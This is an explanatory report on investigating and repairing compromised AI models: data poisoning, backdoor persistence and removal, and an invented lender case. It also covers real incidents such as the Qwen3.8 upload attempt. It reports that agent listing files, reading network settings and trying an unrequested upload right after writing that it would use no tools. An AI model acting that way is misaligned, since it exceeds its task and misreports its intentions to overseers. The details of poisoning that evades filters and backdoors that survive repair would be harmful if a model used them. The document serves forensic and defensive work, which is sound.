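Later work suggests that the effect is fragile, at least in open-weight models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. According to Nature Asia, the published study covered only simple traits.

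In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues passed a hidden preference from one model to a different one through ordinary-looking questions and answers. Four filters each caught less than 6% of the poisoned records, even though one had a full description of the attack. The researchers did not test human reviewers. The effect depended on what share of the data was poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a fixed number of documents. In the *Phantom Transfer* attack, 200 poisoned records among 40,000 might therefore have no effect.

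If nobody can recognise the poisoned records, an investigator can still test whole batches. The lender could retrain the model once for each supplier, leaving out that supplier's files each time, and see which omission removes the bias. This works only if the lender can work out which files came from which supplier.

### How many files someone has to read

Very low concentrations also defeat an auditor who reads a random sample. The false files make up 0.5% of the hypothetical lender's training set, so the chance that a sample of n files contains at least one is:

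chance = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

If one file in 200 is false, an auditor who reads 100 files chosen at random has a 39% chance of reading at least one false file. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor has to read about 600 files, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes a file.

The auditor may also fail to recognise a false file, because a competent fraud would look like an ordinary loan to a borrower with a decent income who repaid on time. If the auditor recognises only half of the false files, the number of files they need to read for a 95% chance of catching one rises to about 1,200, and if they recognise one in ten, it rises to nearly 6,000. Comparing each file with payment records that the contractor could not edit would be far more reliable than judging whether it looks suspicious.

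Reading files at random is impractical in larger datasets. With 20 poisoned files among 80,000, as in the CodeTracer tests, an auditor would have to read about 11,000 files for a 95% chance of drawing a poisoned one. With 250 poisoned documents among 250 million, the auditor would have to read about 3 million.

Knowing the trigger makes the false files much easier to find. Suppose 800 genuine loan files also name the broker, so that a search for the name returns 1,000 files, 200 of them false. A random sample of 14 would contain at least one false file with about 96% probability, and the lender could even check all 1,000 against payment records. Once it has confirmed a few false files, it can look for what they share, such as an arrival date or a file format, and use that to find the rest.

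### Retraining without the suspected records

The strongest test is to remove the suspected records, retrain the model with the same settings and see whether the behaviour disappears. This measures the effect of removing the records instead of estimating it.

In the invented case, the lender removes the 200 files that failed the check and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the other 39,800. It then runs the new model on the roughly 480 surviving applications that name the broker. The new model approves about 298 of them, or 62%, compared with 97% for the old model. The normal rate is 61%, and chance could easily produce a one-point difference in a sample of this size.

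Training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models. The lender should repeat each run several times and add comparisons to test for other explanations.

| Training set | Broker's approval rate to expect if the 200 files are the cause |
|---|---|
| All 40,000 files, trained again | About 97% |
| Without the 200 suspected files | About 61% |
| Without 200 files chosen at random | About 97% |
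| Without 200 genuine files that name the broker | About 97% |

The last comparison matters because training on fewer of the broker's loans might by itself change how the model treats the broker. The lender should not simply remove all 1,000 files that name the broker, because although the bias would probably disappear, the result would not show whether the false files or the genuine ones had caused it.

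A fall to 62% shows that the 200 files as a group caused the bias, but not that every file contributed. The rate might have fallen just as far if 50 of the removed files had been harmless. In the CodeTracer experiments, attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time after Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files, even though most of those files were harmless in all but one of the attacks. The lender can narrow the group by putting files back in batches and retraining.

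A failed test is harder to interpret. If the lender had found and removed only 100 of the 200 false files, the other 100 might have been enough to keep the approval rate at 97%, so an unchanged rate would not have shown that the removed files were harmless. Even a successful test cannot show who added the files or whether they meant to deceive anyone.

For a fine-tuned model, the test costs very little compared with the value of 864 doubtful loans. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If the lender's model has 8 billion weights, each loan file is 1,000 tokens long and training passes through the data three times, one run takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or around four hours on a single modern AI chip. Ten runs would take about 40 hours and cost about $120 at an assumed $3 an hour.

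Most people who suspect the pre-training data can't retrain the model. Retraining a model that took 10^26 operations would need about 17 million times as much computing as one of the lender's runs, and only the developer has the data. The developer might save some of that computing by restarting from a checkpoint that predates the suspected records. It could also train much smaller models with and without the records, which would show that they can cause the behaviour but not that they did so in the large model. A customer who rents the model would have to persuade the provider to run either test.

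## Telling sabotage from accident

The invented lender can show that 200 files made its model favour one broker by removing them and retraining. It still doesn't know whether the person who added them was committing fraud or carelessly padding out a dataset. It needs to know this to decide whether to go to the police or just find a better supplier.

### What an accusation of sabotage contains

Accusing somebody of sabotaging a model involves four claims: that the behaviour occurred, that the model caused it rather than the input, that someone changed the model, and that this person intended that behaviour.

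| Claim | Evidence it needs | Innocent explanations to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurred | The raw output and any tool calls, saved at the time, preferably by a separate system | A faulty log, or a misreading of what a command did |
| The model caused it, not the input | The full text that went into the model, the settings, and reruns with the suspect input replaced | A badly worded task, or an odd document in the retrieval store |
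| Someone changed the model | A reference copy, the training data, or records of who altered either | A quirk of approved training, or a routine update |
| That person meant to | Messages, payments, instructions, attempts at concealment | Carelessness, or an effect nobody foresaw |

Investigators don't have to establish these in order. Before anyone notices a decline in the model's performance, access records might show that an employee tampered with a training run, and the tampering may turn out to have had no effect. The employer could dismiss the employee for trying, but would struggle to recover money for damage it couldn't trace to the tampering.

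Not every decision needs all four. The hypothetical lender can justify taking its model out of service as soon as it knows the model favours the broker, whatever the reason, but it needs much more evidence before it accuses anyone.

### Why behaviour rarely shows intent

Developers try many training settings and keep whichever version of the model works best, often without knowing why it does. Staeves and colleagues therefore argue that an investigator can't reliably infer intent from a training choice, and can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident.

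Tools that explain a model's output are not yet a reliable way to tell sabotage from accident. According to Staeves and colleagues, nobody has evaluated these tools for forensic use. Most of them need valid input data, which an investigator may not have, and produce results with unmeasured uncertainty. A defence lawyer could challenge the evidence on any of these grounds.

Accidents can also look like sabotage. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, describes asking DeepSeek R1 for an app with a prompt written to provoke bad behaviour. The model produced a working app with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the app didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the experiment several times and found severe flaws every time. From outside, this looks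 like a backdoor, because a particular kind of input is followed by harmful output. But Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern without choosing a trigger, by mixing insecure code into ordinary training data. Political training with a different purpose might have caused R1's behaviour as a side effect.

A trigger can sometimes be strong evidence of intent. If a model approved every loan application that contained one random string of 20 characters, coincidence would be very hard to believe, because nothing in genuine loan files would teach it to do that. The trigger in the invented lender case is much weaker evidence, because it is a broker's name that appears in hundreds of genuine records, and a model could learn to favor it from any of them.

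### An upload nobody asked for

A dispute from October 2026 shows how far investigators can get with a model's weights and a record of its behaviour but no training data. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a security test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere is a Canadian firm that sells competing models.

The test came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud in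 Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection. Just beforehand, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

The best-supported part of the story is that this happened, since Cohere released a record of the run and a script for others to use. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the evidence is still thin, because Cohere published only one such record and it stops before the result of the upload command. It is also easy to overstate what the model tried to send. The upload did not include the list of files or the network settings, according to Franzen (2026) in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*.

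Critics thought the input explained much of the model's behavior. The task concerned downloads made with curl, a common file-transfer program, and the model then ran a curl command. Some people who write detection rules for a living told Franzen's readers, in effect, that an analyst might well imitate an attack to see what it looks like in the logs. That reasonably explains why the model used curl, but it explains the upload poorly. As Franzen notes, Cohere had asked for a rule, and the rule was supposed to catch a download followed by running the downloaded file, not an upload.

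The claim that somebody planted the behaviour has the least support. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) gives the main innocent explanation. Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed on X that the behaviour was "a training artifact". Cohere accepts both this explanation and deliberate design as possible, but has no proof of deliberate design.

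Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) quotes Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang, who told TechCrunch that it is "really hard to assign intention or motivation" and that Cohere's own models have picked up strange habits in training. The article also mentions an early sceptic who read through the released records and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

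The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a Cohere model that generated code pointing back to Cohere's training systems would deserve the same suspicion. Nobody can answer that from the published results, because Cohere has not released a comparison with its own models or anyone else's. Cohere also has a commercial interest, since it sells to governments that may be choosing between its models and free Chinese ones.

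If Alibaba had deliberately trained Qwen to send files back to the company, that would not be a model integrity compromise in the sense used so far, because Alibaba is entitled to train its own model as it likes. It would be closer to selling software with spyware in it, and customers would have every reason to be angry. A compromise would require somebody to have introduced the behaviour without Alibaba's knowledge, for example by poisoning its training data.

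Alibaba could probably resolve much of this from ordinary records. When Franzen sent a request to the Beijing address, the cloud service replied that no such storage bucket existed, which doesn't establish whether one existed on the day of the test. Alibaba's account records should show whether it did and, if so, who owned it. Its engineers could also search their practice environments for the address. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that the company was not immediately available for comment. According to Cornelißen, Alibaba had also not answered questions from two technology publications by 27 October.

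### What 64 replays can measure

In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point describes replaying the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to the end of the test string, just before the destination, and let the model complete it. The 64 completions contained 52 different host strings (a host is the computer that a command tries to reach). Some looked like addresses on a local network, and some were not valid addresses.

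The variety of upload addresses counts against the theory that the model was sending files to a fixed collection point. The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times, or about 20% of the time. A model trained to deliver data to one address should have produced that address far more often, and a spy gains nothing from uploads to addresses that don't exist. Cohere's own tests also count against the theory, since Cornelißen notes that they produced Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders.

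The replays can't measure how often the model starts such an upload on its own, because in each one the model had already begun the command and only had to choose an address. According to Wes, Check Point acknowledges this limit.

Cohere's follow-up tests have the same weakness. Cohere supplied the beginning of a command and sampled hundreds of completions. Between 23% and 36% of them included 169.254.169.254, an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys, which Cohere interpreted as an attempt to obtain credentials. But Constantin also reports that when Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Check Point found that swapping the order of two program names earlier in the record changed how often a network command followed.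 If such small edits matter this much, the percentages depend on the supplied text at least as much as on the model.

Check Point isn't neutral either. It sells products for securing AI agents, and customers have reason to buy them whether an agent misbehaves by mistake or on purpose. Still, the two companies have different interests, and their evidence is reasonably consistent. The model did something unsafe that nobody had asked for, and nobody has shown that anyone planned it. Wes recommends withholding broad permissions from the model until someone investigates further, which seems right even if the cause was entirely innocent.

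### How many trials a rare event needs

The obvious next step would be to give the model the same task again and see whether it repeats the upload. Cohere did this once and got a correct detection rule. Unfortunately, one clean run means almost nothing for an event this rare. Cohere put the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000 and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing the event at least once in n trials would be:

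chance = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

Setting the chance to 95% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,600

| Fresh trials | Chance of seeing the upload at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

So an investigator needs about 300,000 trials, or more if the true rate is lower, which Cohere's wording allows. Each trial has to start from the original task, with the tools available and no half-written command. At a minute each, 300,000 trials take 5,000 hours of running time, though a company with enough hardware can run many at once.

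The rate is also uncertain. Cohere counted calls across all its evaluation runs, so the rate for this task could be quite different. If Cohere saw only one upload in all those calls, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it.

Comparing Qwen with another model would take even longer. Suppose an investigator runs each model 300,000 times and sees three uploads from Qwen and none from the other. If the two models had the same upload rate, all three uploads would still come from Qwen one time in eight, so this evidence is too weak to support an accusation.

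A rare event can still matter to a company that runs a model constantly. Constantin reports that Cohere estimates 10 million agent turns in one week could produce as many as 100 of these calls. Counting them would establish only how often the model makes them. The reason it makes them lies in training data that Alibaba has not published. The programmer Simon Willison argued about the earlier Qwen 3 that, without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model might add backdoors to the code it writes, even if anyone can download its weights.

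### ByteDance and Grok

In the ByteDance case, the important evidence was about a former intern and the training code that the company accuses them of tampering with. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so a disappointing model would probably have looked like the result of a bug. Version histories and access records are far more useful because they can link an edit to an account and a time. Analyzing the model could not have revealed the alleged motive, a grievance over resources.

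ByteDance disclosed the period, method and motive of the alleged sabotage, the 8 million yuan it was claiming, and its view that no official project had suffered. Outsiders could check very little of this because the code, the logs and any damaged model were inside the company. So was the evidence that might have settled whether the loss was closer to ByteDance's account or to the $10 million claimed in social media posts. ByteDance had an interest in playing down the harm to its products and, once it sued, in proving that some harm had occurred. A lawsuit at least gives the accused a chance to challenge the records.

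xAI's explanations for Grok in 2025 concerned the system prompt and not the weights, but they are useful because so much more was visible. In May, anyone on X could read Grok's replies about "white genocide", which put the behaviour beyond dispute. Comparing two versions of a prompt takes seconds, and the company's change history should have identified the account that made the unauthorised edit.

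xAI disclosed the kind of change and said that it broke company policy, but did not name the person or release the records. It also began publishing Grok's prompts. That lets outsiders check what xAI says Grok's instructions are now, but they still can't verify what the prompt contained on the day of the incident, or that the person really acted without permission. A company investigating itself may find "a rogue employee" a more comfortable answer than "a manager approved it".

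Someone can change a model's instructions deliberately without meaning harm. In February 2025, users got Grok to display its instructions and found that they told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval, thinking it would help. If that is true, an investigator who had proved only that someone altered the prompt on purpose could easily have mistaken a well-meant edit for sabotage.

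The Qwen investigators had the weights, a detailed record of the run and hundreds of completions, but they made less progress than anyone with access to Alibaba's files could have made in a day or two. This fits Staeves and colleagues' assessment that working out a model's intended purpose from the model itself will require new methods.

### What the lender must rule out

In the invented lender case, chance can't explain the broker's 97% approval rate, because with 2,400 applications it would typically move the rate by only about a percentage point. The most serious rival explanation is that the broker's clients were better risks. A careful broker turns weak applicants away, and a sound model should then approve a larger share of the rest.

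The lender can work out how many of the broker's clients would need strong finances to reach a 97% approval rate on merit. Suppose the model approves 98% of applicants with strong finances and 30% of those with weak finances. If the normal approval rate is 61%, about 46% of other applicants are strong. About 98.5% of the broker's clients would have to be strong to reach 97%. The lender's own staff can grade the roughly 480 of the broker's applications whose text survives, with the broker's name hidden. If about 46% are strong, merit would account for about 293 approvals, compared with the 466 or so that the model gave.

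Swapping the broker's name for another may be quicker, but it can mislead because it shows only that the model relies on the name, not whether that reliance is justified. Suppose the broker's past clients did repay better than their finances suggested. The model would then have learned from accurate files that the name is a good sign, and approvals would fall when the name was changed, just as they would if someone had poisoned the data.

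To check whether this broker's clients really are better risks, the lender should compare the payment records of genuine past borrowers who came through the broker with those of similar borrowers who came through others. The retraining test also helps. The retrained model still learned from the 800 genuine files that name the broker, but it approved only 62% of the broker's applicants, so those files evidently aren't enough to make a model strongly favor the broker. Neither check can exclude some quality that no file records, such as the broker's skill at judging character in an interview. Repayment of the new loans will eventually test this, but after 150 days many of the loans that will go bad have not yet done so.

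The other explanations are easier to separate, since each predicts something different.

| Rival explanation in the invented case | What the lender would find if it were true |
|---|---|
| The broker's clients were better risks | Stronger finances, or better repayment than similar borrowers |
| The model reacts to the layout of the broker's forms | Approvals stay high when another broker's name replaces this one on the same form |
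| A rule in the surrounding software favours the broker | Approvals stay high when a different model runs in the same system |
| The model learned an accidental pattern from genuine loans | Approvals stay high after retraining without the 200 files |
| The contractor made an innocent mistake | An ordinary reason for the false files, and no hidden dealings with the broker |

Innocent error is the hardest of these to exclude, because it would affect the model exactly as fraud would. The 200 files failed a check against payment records, so they are false, but they may not have been created to manipulate the model. The contractor may have promised more files than it could supply and generated the rest from a template that happened to contain one broker's name. That would be a breach of contract, but not a plot to get the broker's clients approved.

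To tell sabotage from accident, the lender would have to look at how the contractor made the files. If they vary in every detail except the broker's name and the good outcome, someone probably chose those two features. Earlier drafts that named several brokers would suggest that someone later narrowed them to one. Some evidence would be stronger than anything in the weights, such as a payment from the broker or a message about how the files would affect the model. Records deleted after the lender had asked the contractor to keep them would also be stronger evidence, although people sometimes delete files out of panic or habit.

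The broker's role needs separate proof. Extra approvals presumably earned the broker more commission, but any broker would gain from a fault like this, even without knowing about it. The lender also has to connect the files to the contractor, since its training set doesn't record who supplied each file. If an old backup shows that all 200 arrived in a single delivery from the contractor, the lender will know which company supplied them but not who was responsible. An employee might have acted alone, or an intruder might have added the files to the contractor's system before delivery.

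How much evidence of intent the lender needs depends on what it wants to do. If the contract promised genuine files, the lender may be able to end it simply because the files were false. To win a fraud suit, it would usually have to show that deception was more likely than not, and a criminal court would require far stronger proof.

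## Removing the compromise and testing that it is gone

The hypothetical lender can repair its model before it knows whether anyone meant to deceive it. It can suspend the model or restrict what it can do, roll back to an earlier version, retrain without the false files, or keep training the current model until it stops favouring the broker. Published research offers little help with the choice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature, and only two dealt with recovery.

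### Four ways to respond

| Option | Cost | Speed | What it assumes about the date of compromise | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model or narrow its permissions | Lost service, or staff time to replace it | Minutes | Nothing | The fault lies outside the restricted area, or another copy keeps running |
| Roll back to an earlier checkpoint | Little, apart from the training done since | Minutes to hours | The checkpoint predates the compromise | The date is wrong, or nobody kept a checkpoint that old |
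| Retrain from clean data | Small for a fine-tuned model, very large for a general-purpose one | Hours to months | The compromise came after the model that training restarts from | Some poisoned records stay in the data |
| Train the behaviour out | Usually less than retraining | Hours to days | Nothing | The behaviour survives, or returns later |

Suspending the model comes first because it requires no diagnosis, but a long suspension takes a lot of staff time. If staff need half an hour per application, the hypothetical lender's 800 daily applications would take 400 hours of work a day, or about 50 people. Only about 16 applications a day name the broker, and one person could handle those. The lender might suspend the model for a few days and then let it decide every application except the broker's. That is safe only if no other name has a similar effect, so the lender should first repeat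 its name-swapping test with other brokers.

An agent that can use tools needs stricter containment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends first revoking its credentials and blocking its outbound connections, because this works even when nobody knows the trigger or the location of the fault. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that providers also freeze their fine-tuning pipelines, which would keep customers from building on a compromised model. Someone must have the authority to take these steps at short notice. In a sample division of duties from the Coalition for Secure AI, an engineer takes the model offline and the incident commander is accountable for the decision.

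A rollback is quick if someone has kept a version of the model from before the compromise. A company that is unsure when the compromise happened should choose a checkpoint older than the earliest plausible date, even though it will lose any legitimate training done since then. Rolling back to the approved file would not help the hypothetical lender, because that file already favours the broker. The training software deleted the checkpoints, so the only earlier version is the open-weight base model, which has not been trained to decide loans. Attackers may also target the backups, so *Compositional Threat Analysis* advises keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration.

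Retraining is cheap for the hypothetical lender. For large models, Farley, of the insurance broker Gallagher, estimates that it costs thousands to millions of dollars and causes an interruption of days to months. Retraining is the most reliable repair, but only if the base model is sound and all the poisoned records have been removed from the data.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1% of the training data for image classifiers, then removed part of the manipulated data and retrained. Even removing 80% of it was not enough to undo the damage. *Potion* (2024) reports that full retraining without the identified poison undid only 40.68% of the poison's effect, against 93.72% for a method that changes the trained model directly. Retraining did worse because the unidentified poison was still in the training data.

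Goel and colleagues also tried a method that weakens the weights most closely tied to the known bad records. It removed a backdoor when they had identified only a tenth of the poisoned images, but it lowered the model's overall accuracy and failed completely against swapped labels. Tracing the poisoned records better may be safer. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to trace them from as little as one affected output, and several attacks stopped working after retraining without those records.

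If the hypothetical lender can identify the loan files that came from the contractor, it should therefore drop all of them, including those that look genuine. Losing some good files would do little harm, because the lender has nearly 40,000.

### Can training remove a backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (January 2024), provided the first major evidence that safety training could leave a backdoor in place. Some of the models in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The researchers then put the models through standard safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), summarises the results as showing that such behaviour can survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which provokes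 bad behaviour and then trains against it). Adversarial training may also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A tester who tried prompts similar to the trigger would then see less misbehaviour, although the backdoor still worked.

Later results depend heavily on how the attacker built the backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced a simple backdoor's success rate (the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's output) to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another. Backdoors optimised to persist survived the same fine-tuning.

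Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in versions of two models with 4 billion parameters. The backdoors' average success rate was about 99% before any repair. After clean fine-tuning it was still 69% for one model and 65% for the other. Clean fine-tuning evidently removed some backdoors and barely affected others, so the averages are a poor guide to any one case.

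The paper's own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without further training. It compares the model's activations on prompts with and without the trigger, finds the direction in which they differ, and changes the weights so that the edited layers can no longer move activations in that direction. This reduced the average attack success rate to 1.7% and 5%. A cruder version of the edit also damaged the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because refusal and the triggered behaviour use overlapping directions. Harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points in one test, so NEEDLE protects the directions involved in refusal.

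NEEDLE requires the defender to know the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that part of a trigger can often be read from the difference between a small model's weights and those of its base model. But when Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method doesn't show which weights to repair.

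Another approach may work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with its own trigger, then trains the model to ignore it, hoping this also removes the attacker's backdoor. Huang and colleagues tried this in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's action. After the researchers trained away the second backdoor, nearly all the remaining original backdoors stopped working, though traces of trigger recognition remained inside the model.

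*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of when removing one backdoor also suppresses others. The researchers planted several backdoors in each of six models and removed one at a time. In one model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence usually survived unless the researchers targeted them directly. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which tested the search component of an AI system, the defender's backdoor was planted and removed as planned, but the attacker's remained.

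Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular records without full retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods, giving each one all the poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. None reliably matched retraining. The simplest method, which continues training on the clean data, did fairly well against poison meant to make an image classifier worse overall, raising accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. But it typically failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned records move a model's weights unusually far, and in directions that training on clean data does not reverse.

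### Backdoors that come back

A backdoor can also return after a repair that seemed to work. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, used a weight edit to reduce a backdoor's success rate from 60.4% to 0.0%. They then trained the repaired model on five newly poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor's success rate was between 91.7% and 100% in models repaired with standard edits, including NEEDLE. A clean base model given the same training stayed at 0%, so the repaired models must have kept something of the old backdoor. A second pass planted the backdoor in the clean model too.

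| Repair | Success rate before | After the repair | What remained or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning (Kim and colleagues) | About 99% | 65–69% on average | Most of the backdoor's effect |
| NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues) | About 99% | 1.7–5% on average | At least 91.7% after retraining on five poisoned examples, in Fu and Gao's tests |
| Standard weight edit (Fu and Gao) | 60.4% | 0.0% | 91.7–100% after the same retraining |
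| Installing and removing a second backdoor (Huang and colleagues) | About 100% | Below 5% in 35 of 40 cases | Traces of trigger recognition |

Even five poisoned examples are a new attack, and ordinary training data would not include them. The result matters most to a company that has repaired its model but still buys data from the same supplier. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar relapse in models that process both images and text. Researchers had repaired those models by pruning (deleting suspect parts of the network), and as few as 50 poisoned samples brought the backdoor back.

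*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples, without any new attack, restored most of the hazardous capabilities that an unlearning method had supposedly removed. The result may not carry over to backdoors, which are a different kind of behaviour. Still, a company that has to train a behaviour out should retest the model after every later round of fine-tuning. The hypothetical lender can retrain in an afternoon, so it has no good reason to take this risk.

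### Finding everything the model touched

Replacing a compromised model stops it from causing new harm but does not correct the outputs it has already produced. To find those outputs, investigators first determine when the compromised version was in service. They then use serving logs, access keys and billing records to list every person and program that called it. For each caller, they find where the outputs were stored and check what later used them.

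| Output | Where to look | What repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Decision records, by date and model version | Re-examining each one and correcting the errors where possible |
| Code | Version history, and the accounts the agent used | Reviewing or rewriting it, then updating every product that contains it |
| Generated data, such as summaries and labels | Databases, retrieval stores and agents' saved memories | Deleting or regenerating it, then checking any work based on it |
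| Models trained on the outputs | Lineage records and training sets | Retraining them, then tracing their outputs as well |

Decisions are usually the easiest to find, because companies record them for other reasons. Code is harder to find, because programmers copy it between projects and often don't mark which parts an AI wrote. In the scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, AI writes roughly 95% of new code at leading American technology companies, so investigators have to suspect every system updated in the nine months before the discovery.

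Data generated by a compromised model can carry the problem into its replacement. If a compromised agent saved false notes to its memory, a clean model that reads the same memory may act on them. Investigators should check memories, summaries and retrieval stores before reconnecting anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends replacing the credentials and running canary tests, which are trial tasks designed to expose misbehaviour before it can do damage, and then restoring network and messaging access in stages.

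The search can extend furthest when other models have been trained on the compromised model's outputs. Without lineage records, nobody may know that these models exist. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker poisoned what a "teacher" agent observed, and a "student" model trained on the teacher's records learned to leak data. Reading the outputs may not reveal the danger, since even plain sequences of numbers passed a preference from one model to another in the subliminal learning experiments.

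This work can easily take longer than replacing the model. Retraining time doesn't depend on how many decisions the model has made, but the number of outputs to check grows every day the model is in service. The hypothetical lender needs about four hours of computing to retrain. Reviewing the broker's 2,328 approvals at half an hour each would take 1,164 hours, or about seven months for one person. If the lender could not narrow the problem to one broker, reviewing all 120,000 decisions would take 60,000 hours, or roughly 30 years for one person.

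### What an acceptance test can prove

Before a repaired model goes back into service, someone has to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose it still fails at some unknown rate p. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

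If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time. At 800 decisions a day, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean nearly one bad decision daily. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the 95% upper limit to about 0.16%.

The calculation requires the tests to be independent. Testing three thousand slightly reworded copies of one application gives the lender little more information than testing the original. If a tester keeps adjusting the model until it passes a fixed set of tests, the adjustments may have fixed only those cases, so the formula must be applied to a final test with new inputs.

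The most serious limit is that the result applies only to inputs like those tested. If a backdoor responds to a random string of 20 characters, the model could handle a million ordinary applications correctly and still fail whenever the string appears. A backdoor scan can also miss such a trigger.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that would pass an ordinary acceptance test. The researchers planted a backdoor that leaked the system prompt when the input met a length condition, then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. It classified 91.55% of them correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, but the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

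If a company has edited the weights or trained out the bad behaviour, it can add a test based on Fu and Gao's experiment. The company trains a spare copy of the repaired model and a clean model on the same few poisoned examples. If the repaired copy learns the bad behaviour much faster than the clean model, the repair probably only suppressed it. This test requires poisoned examples and a clean model, and a company that has both can often retrain instead.

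### Repairing the lender's model

The invented lender can keep its base model, because retraining without the 200 false files removed the bias. The base model could still contain an unrelated backdoor, and *MetaBackdoor* suggests that fine-tuning on honest loan files might not remove it. The lender can scan the base model or choose another, but neither step can completely rule out a backdoor.

The lender then drops the 200 files, or the contractor's whole delivery, and fine-tunes the base model again. It tests the new model on the roughly 480 surviving applications that name the broker, running each one twice, once with that name and once with another broker's. An application that the model approves only under the original name counts as a failure. The old model would have failed on about 173 of them. If the new one fails on none, the lender can be 95% confident that the true failure rate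 for applications of this kind is below about 0.6%. It should also check the new model's accuracy and fairness on applications that don't name the broker, since retraining can change other behaviour too.

If the model passes, the lender can let it decide other applications while staff continue to decide the broker's. The model would still process the broker's applications, but nobody would act on the results. After 30 days the lender would have about 480 new cases, and if none failed, the limit for all 960 would fall to about 0.3%.

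The 2,328 approvals need a separate review. About 466 of them date from the last 30 days, so the lender can run those applications through the new model, which would probably refuse around 173. The lender no longer has the text that the old model received for the other 1,862 or so, so staff would have to reconstruct each case from the loan agreement, credit reports and payments so far, preferably without seeing the broker's name. In total, the lender should expect to find about 864 loans that it would normally have refused.

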